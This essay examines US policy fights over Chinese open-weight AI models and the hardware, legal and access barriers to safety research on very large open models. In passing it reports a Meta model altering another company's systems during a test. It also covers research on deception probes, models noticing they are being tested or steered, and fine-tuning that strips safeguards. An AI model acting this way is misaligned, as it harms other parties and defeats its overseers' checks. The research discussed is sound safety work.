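Like SCO's claims about Linux, these accusations cast suspicion on a rival's product without establishing what its users did wrong. But nobody has demanded a licence fee from users of Kimi K3, and the agencies have been more specific than SCO was when it first wrote to Linux users. Their advisory recommends no action by users of Chinese models. It recommends three immediate steps for American AI companies, which are to detect suspicious accounts, slightly alter their models' answers to make them less useful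 for training, and share information with one another.

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of this distillation broke the law. The Just Security essay against a ban notes that an American company could complain to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods, and that the accused developer could then see the evidence and answer it. Anthropic has instead relied mainly on technical defences. According to Zhou, the company said that these defences left distillers able to extract 90 to 99 percent less reasoning text, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. A company may reasonably prefer a fix that works in weeks to a case that takes years, but this leaves the legal question open and its competitors' models under suspicion.

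### Congress investigates three users

In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies that used Chinese AI models. The committees asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China announced the results on November 20 in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The committees warned that American companies could become dependent on Chinese models, as they had on telecoms equipment from Huawei, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. An AI model is harder to trace than equipment because people can rename it and build it into other products. The committees also noted that licences were getting stricter for large commercial users.

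Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, records of which models a product contains, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models for federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Congress can debate these specific proposals, but much of the supporting evidence is harder to examine because the committees relied partly on classified briefings and put some of their material in a classified annex.

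The investigation may also have put pressure on companies that broke no law. A business that reads about Airbnb and DoorDash could decide against using a cheaper model to avoid a letter from Congress. The three companies did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, and there is no public sign that any of them dropped the models. DoorDash signed an industry letter defending open weights in July, while the committees were investigating the company.

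### Who signed the industry letter

That letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The list later grew to about 270. It includes large companies, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the interpretability research company Goodfire, but no universities.

The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give researchers more computing power. They conceded that open weights carry risks, but argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that many people examining a model can find and fix its weaknesses. On distillation, they wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying and no broad restrictions on the technique.

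Many of the signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Nvidia also planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight AI over five years. The article also suggests that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, signed to avoid depending on a single supplier. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had fought SB 1047, signed too, since the start-ups they fund need cheap models.

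OpenAI and Google joined within days, although most of their own models are closed. Anthropic did not sign. Commercial interest therefore does not reliably predict a company's position, though OpenAI may have wanted to avoid appearing hostile to open models. Microsoft's signature marks a change from its patent warnings of 2007.

The letter is no more precise than some of the warnings it responds to. It does not identify which restrictions its signatories considered premature, and it never mentions China, although the dispute was mostly about Chinese models. Testing its claim that openness may be among the most important paths to AI safety would require years of evidence.

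The signatories and their allies may have won more than they requested. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing small technology companies.

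MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from review. He also thinks a government could make dangerous weights hard to get by acting against the sites that host them. That might deter casual users, but it would certainly keep law-abiding universities from getting the weights, so any such rule would need an exception for research.

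### The rules in force in early December 2026

The dispute had produced few binding rules for users. No federal law prohibited Americans from downloading Chinese weights or using them commercially. Zhou reports that the administration had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October.

| Measure | Status | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Zhipu | In force since January 2025 | Mainly people who send items to Zhipu |
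| Defence law excluding DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems | Passed in December 2025 | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Homeland Security order removing DeepSeek | Issued in July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies |
| State bans, such as Texas's | In force | State employees and devices |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest AI developers |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips | In force since November 19, 2026 | Mainly data centres serving Chinese companies |
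| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in October 2026 | Would cover federal agencies and their software suppliers |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Proposed | Would cover the Pentagon's use of ten Chinese companies' models |

Section 1651 would also cover models that others had derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging, so a company that sells software to the Pentagon would need to know where every model in its product came from. The China FIREWALL Act would let agencies make exceptions for security research. In mid-October, the House and the Senate still had separate versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

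Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September. Official warnings could help users if they come with published tests, but vague warnings would add to the uncertainty.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the chip rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia. The rule was not primarily about open weights, but it might still affect researchers by slowing the release of new models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as losing access to both American chips and the outputs of American models.

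### Did threats alone make anyone drop a model?

No company or university appears to have said publicly that it stopped using downloaded weights because of a threatened rule. Several American companies adopted Chinese models despite the legal risk. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf integrated Zhipu's models even though Zhipu was the only leading open-weight developer that the US government had clearly put on the Entity List. Axios and the House committees both found that American companies were using more Chinese models in 2026.

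The clearest cases of avoidance involve DeepSeek's app. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of companies had blocked it, mostly because they feared their data would reach the Chinese government. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that his employees were not allowed to use the app. Microsoft still offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, because a copy on its own servers sends nothing to China. These companies were reacting to a privacy risk, so their decisions provide little evidence about legal threats against the weights.

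Microsoft has become more careful about what it promises. According to the essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft originally said it had tested R1 for safety, but its documentation now states that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves evaluation to the customer. Fear of liability could explain the change, but so could the cost of testing thousands of models. The models remain available.

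Universities have restricted DeepSeek mainly where a state order required it, as in Texas, so most were following a rule rather than reacting to legal uncertainty. Zhou expects federal contractors and regulated companies to use fewer Chinese models if procurement rules tighten, which is plausible but remains a forecast.

A company that chose an American model would have no reason to announce it, just as companies in 2003 had no reason to tell SCO about their Linux plans. Overall use could also rise even as the most exposed users cut back. Researchers could check for this by comparing federal contractors with similar companies that sell nothing to the government, before and after the threats of July 2026. If only the contractors cut back, and did so before any new procurement rule applied to them, the threats would be a likely cause.

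## Who does research on the largest open-weight models

The harm from restricting open-weight models depends partly on who does safety research on the largest ones. A few groups have studied the internals of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and at least one has done so with a trillion-parameter model. Besides legal permission, they needed a lot of hardware, and engineers who could make it work.

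### Who can look inside

The staff of a closed-model company have the fullest access to its models. They can read the weights and activations, check the training data and retrain a model to test an idea. Government testing institutes and a few outside evaluators get part of this access to some models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the usual arrangement as an individually negotiated contract whose terms are rarely public.

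Researchers can study an open-weight model without negotiating access with its developer. A doctoral student in Brazil may examine DeepSeek R1 as freely as a government institute, and neither has to show DeepSeek the results before publishing them. But the student still needs a computer that can load the model.

### Why many experiments start small

Several white-box safety studies from 2026 used models that fit on one or two high-end chips. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), from Queen Mary University of London, looked for signs of deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in a single model with 8 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied whether six open-weight models, the largest with 49 billion parameters, register that someone is testing them. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested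 the behaviour of both open and closed models, but its experiments on activations covered only three open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, because the closed models' activations were unavailable.

These examples don't show what share of safety research uses small models. A researcher can repeat an experiment many times on a small model for the price of one attempt on a very large one. This helps with work like Bajwa and Poesio's, which compared six ways of building a probe for each of three behaviours and also had to choose among the model's layers. But results from small models may not hold for the models people are most worried about.

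### Inside R1 and Kimi K2

The interpretability company Goodfire has published work on two much larger models. In 2025 it released two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. According to its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, these were the first public sparse autoencoders for a model of that size.

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. Let *h* be the vector of activations at one layer for one token. The autoencoder computes a long list of feature strengths, *f₁* to *fₙ*, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild an approximation of *h*:

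*ĥ* = *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature, and *b* is a constant vector. In a common version, training looks for the directions and strengths that make this sum as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + … + *fₙ*)

The first part is the error in the approximation. The second part penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what it stands for. One of R1's features seemed to represent backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

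Researchers can also steer a model by adding α*d*, a multiple of one feature's direction, to its activations while it writes. Goodfire found that this worked on R1's reasoning only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When Goodfire increased α too far, R1 sometimes went back to its original behaviour before its answers became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen either effect in models that don't reason at length before answering.

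The second effect matters for safety because someone might try to suppress dishonest answers by steering. Goodfire suspected that R1 detects when its activations are disturbed and corrects itself, but had not tested this systematically. The finding doesn't prove that researchers need very large models. R1 differs from earlier models in training as well as size, so a small reasoning model might react the same way.

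Goodfire later trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers could turn features up or down while the model was reasoning. The post is mainly about engineering and reports no systematic test of a safety problem.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applied a cheaper method of finding features to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a million activations and a consumer graphics card. The features looked interpretable, but collecting enough activations from such a large model for a full benchmark would have cost too much.

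Other studies of very large open models needed only the models' answers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported on NIST's website that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. White-box work might explain this difference. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's newer and larger model for honesty, resistance to misuse and other properties in August, soon after the model's launch.

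| Model | Parameters | Study | Method | Needed the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* | Finding features | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Goodfire | Sparse autoencoders and steering | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | Goodfire | Sparse autoencoder and steering | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | CAISI, published by NIST | Tests of ability and censorship | No |
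| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Agarwal, Anzen Research | Behavioural audit | No |

The table is not a complete list. Casper and colleagues write that R1 made independent safety research possible, and Goodfire's work is one of the two examples they cite. Goodfire was independent of DeepSeek, but it is a company with outside investors and its own software for running huge models, so a university group might not be able to do the same work with the same weights.

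### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. Most of them belong to 896 "experts", parts of the network that specialise during training. Each token passes through only 16 of these experts, so the model uses 104 billion parameters at a time. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts.

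The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

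| | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 2.8 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| H100s needed to hold them | 35 | 18 |
| Rent per hour at $2.74 | $96 | $49 |
| Rent per hour at $3.53 | $124 | $64 |

Moonshot publishes the weights at about half a byte each, so the right-hand column is closer to what a researcher would face. But after loading the weights, 18 chips would have almost no memory left for running the model. Cloud companies often rent H100s in servers of eight, and three servers would leave about half a terabyte free. At the lower price, they would cost $66 an hour, which comes to about $10,500 for 160 hours or about $47,000 for a 30-day month of continuous use.

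A funded laboratory could afford the first amount, but few students could. Prices also change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that, on another index, the rent for an H100 rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 in early September. Newer chips make the work simpler, though not necessarily cheaper. Hugging Face lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with Kimi K3, and eight B300s have enough memory for the whole model.

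Fine-tuning can take far more memory than running a model. A common rule of thumb is that training every parameter takes 16 bytes per parameter. For Kimi K3, that would be 45 terabytes, which would require 560 H100s and cost more than $1,500 an hour. Researchers can avoid most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) used adapters to train a model with about 118 billion parameters on a single server with eight chips, processing at least 17,000 tokens a second. At that speed, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example of the American research team, would take about ten minutes once everything was working. Kimi K3 is about 24 times as large, so the same method would need more machines.

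### The engineering takes skill

Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking in about six hours, using ten servers with eight chips each. At the October price for H100s, those 480 chip-hours would have cost about $1,300, and getting the system to work that fast was harder than paying for the chips.

The engineers started with SGLang, a free program that runs large models efficiently. It was not designed for recording activations, and its methods for saving time caused several problems:

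- SGLang mixes tokens from many texts together to keep the chips busy. The engineers had to label each activation so they could later match it to the right text.
- Each chip computes only part of a layer. The engineers recorded the activations at a point where the eight chips had already combined their results.
- Saving data to a disk is slow. The engineers first copied the activations to a spare area of each chip's memory, then moved them out while the model continued with the next tokens.

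Goodfire gives 100 tokens a second as an example speed for a naive approach, and recording 3 billion tokens at that speed would take 347 days. Goodfire estimates that a better but still simple method would have taken nearly a week on the same ten servers. A full week would cost about $37,000 at the same price per chip. A team without specialist engineers could therefore still do the work, but it would need much more money.

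Storage is another constraint. Goodfire's recording covered one layer and filled 33 terabytes even after compression. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, each with 7,168 activations per token, so recording all of them for 3 billion tokens at two bytes per activation would take about 4,000 terabytes. A team would have to choose a few layers in advance and might choose badly. In their much smaller model, Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer depended on the behaviour and the data, and that the best layer for steering could come well before the best for detection.

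### Sharing the machines

Shared facilities can spare researchers much of this expense. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University in Boston runs open models and lets researchers read and change their activations over the internet. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes it as a project for US researchers that uses DeltaAI, a national supercomputer. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama among its models, but Kimi K3 is nearly seven times as large. The ITDA study used software from the NDIF project to collect the Llama model's activations.

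*eDIF* (2025) tested whether Europe could have a similar service. Academics at Ansbach and Heilbronn supervised the project, the NDIF team advised it, and it used computers at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. It was a feasibility study, so it doesn't show that European researchers now have such access to the largest models.

Other public facilities offer large models mainly as tools. The Czech academic computing centre CERIT-SC (2026) made DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, available through a chat window and a programming interface in May. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States launched a service that gives Energy Department researchers remote access to AI models for analysing data and making predictions, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). Scientists can use such services without access to the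 models' activations. But a centre that already runs a large open model has dealt with the largest expense and might be able to add white-box access with software like NDIF's.

At a shared facility, the host downloads the weights and accepts the licence, so individual researchers have less legal checking to do. But if the host's lawyers refuse a model, everyone who depends on the facility loses access to that model.

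### How much does the law matter?

DeepSeek R1 allows a rough comparison of legal and hardware barriers, because its licence imposes almost no conditions. Goodfire still considered the model too hard for most independent researchers to run, so it published databases of the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Clearer law would not have removed this hardware barrier.

Some institutions have also used Chinese models despite the political dispute over them. Goodfire, an American company, examined two Chinese models whose developers US officials have since accused of distillation. CERIT-SC offered its users both Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These cases show that legal ambiguity doesn't stop everyone, but they don't show how many groups it stopped.

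The hypothetical university from the theory of legal claims faced a $3 million lawsuit with a probability between 0.1 and 10 percent. Its expected loss was therefore between $3,000, which would pay for less than two days on three H100 servers, and $300,000, which would pay for more than six months. As long as nobody can narrow that range, the university can't tell whether the legal risk or the computing would cost more.

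Who does this research also depends on the kind of research. Reading activations carries little legal risk but may need a lot of hardware, while publishing altered weights is legally riskier even if the model was small and cheap to train. Legal ambiguity is therefore more likely to affect the release of modified models than interpretability research.

Researchers who are nervous about Chinese models have some alternatives. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters from the American company Arcee AI and two partners. At one byte per parameter, the model fits on a single server with eight H100s, at a third of the cost of the three servers needed for Kimi K3. A group that switched from Kimi K3 to Trinity Large might be avoiding legal trouble, saving money or both.

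Even with money and legal clarity, outsiders can't get a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In Moonshot's own tests in July 2026, Kimi K3 was almost level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tasks and well behind on others. It scored 88.3 against 88.0 on a test of command-line work, but 43.5 against 53.3 on a set of difficult academic questions. Researchers can learn a lot from a model this strong, but for a while they will be unable to study any danger that appears first in a closed model.

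Fear of liability might lead a developer to withhold a model's weights, as opponents of California's SB 1047 warned. But a company can also earn more by charging for access to a model than by releasing its weights, so withholding them is weak evidence that it fears liability.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and quick decisions by governments on whether insurers may exclude AI. Some of its many contributors evidently thought legal exposure was a real obstacle, but the recommendations don't measure how large an obstacle it is. The figures from SourceForge and DuPont's mice can't replace that measurement because they concern property claims.

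### Could supervised access do the job?

Some people would prefer outsiders to study closed models under supervision, on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface. This would protect the weights while letting researchers study the most capable models and perhaps learn things that weights alone don't reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors should see a company's training processes, internal records and use of computing power, and be able to interview its staff.

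The main weakness of assessments that use non-public information is their lack of independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers can strongly influence their timing, scope and publication. A researcher who finds something embarrassing may need the company's permission to publish it, and may want to be invited back. Someone who has downloaded a model needs no permission to publish criticism of it. The paper suggests rules to limit developers' influence, such as standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. These rules would help, but they haven't been generally adopted yet.

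Open weights also make results easier to check. A second team can download the same weights years later, whereas a company may change or retire a closed model soon after the first study. The company could keep old versions for researchers, but it would have to pay for this and agree to give the second team access.

The same weights can produce different results depending on how they are run. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning switched on and a content filter in place. Agarwal also tested the official weights on another company's computers, without reasoning or a content filter. Anyone repeating the audit would need to know which set-up produced which answer.

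Researchers may also need the training data to explain a result, but most releases leave it out. Without it, a researcher who finds a strange feature may never learn where it came from. Some developers of large models aim to be more open. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of models as open source. The largest has 375 billion parameters and, among the open-weight models in the paper's comparison, came first on two tests and second on eight.

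Supervised access is also limited to the people a developer admits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accrediting auditors, which makes sense for someone who will certify a company's safety claims but less sense for a doctoral student with an untested idea. In biology, most of the additional senior authors who used DuPont's mice after the licence terms eased had not worked with them before, so a system that admits only established experts might miss useful work. But many of the same people can't use open weights either, because the hardware is too expensive.

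Supervised access is better for checking a company's claims about its own best model, because researchers can't test those claims on another developer's open-weight model. It is a poor substitute for open weights in exploratory research and in replicating experiments. NDIF is a useful compromise because it supervises the machines without giving the model's developer control over the findings.

### The harm that open weights add

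Some safety research on open-weight models is needed only because people can download them. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which they group under five aims:

1. Choose training data that keep a model from learning dangerous skills.
2. Train models so that their safeguards are hard to remove.
3. Test how dangerous a model becomes after someone tampers with it.
4. Release models in stages, so that developers can find problems before publishing the weights.
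5. Trace where models go and how people use them.

Developers of closed models have some of these problems too. Several of the tampering attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used fine-tuning services that companies sell. But a company can watch for such attacks and close the attacker's account.

Casper et al. and Bengio et al. both report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making sexual images of children with AI. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have been fragile. Bengio et al. report that researchers reversed them by fine-tuning models on fewer than 100 examples.

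Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, since a model can't easily recover what it never learned. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some studies, but another found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It seems less useful against simple tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering out hacking knowledge may not be worthwhile, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

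Tse and colleagues note that users who fine-tune a model on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident, and that a flaw in one popular model can spread to many products built on it. The developer can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it. The framework by Tse and colleagues leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Critics of open release might disagree, and Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models.

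Research that makes a downloadable model harder to misuse should not count as a benefit of open weights, because it mostly repairs a problem that the release created. Interpretability research on the same model is different, since its findings may also apply to closed models.

High costs limit misuse as well as research. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-funded groups. But an organised criminal group could afford $66 an hour more easily than many students could, and once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards, others can download the modified model.
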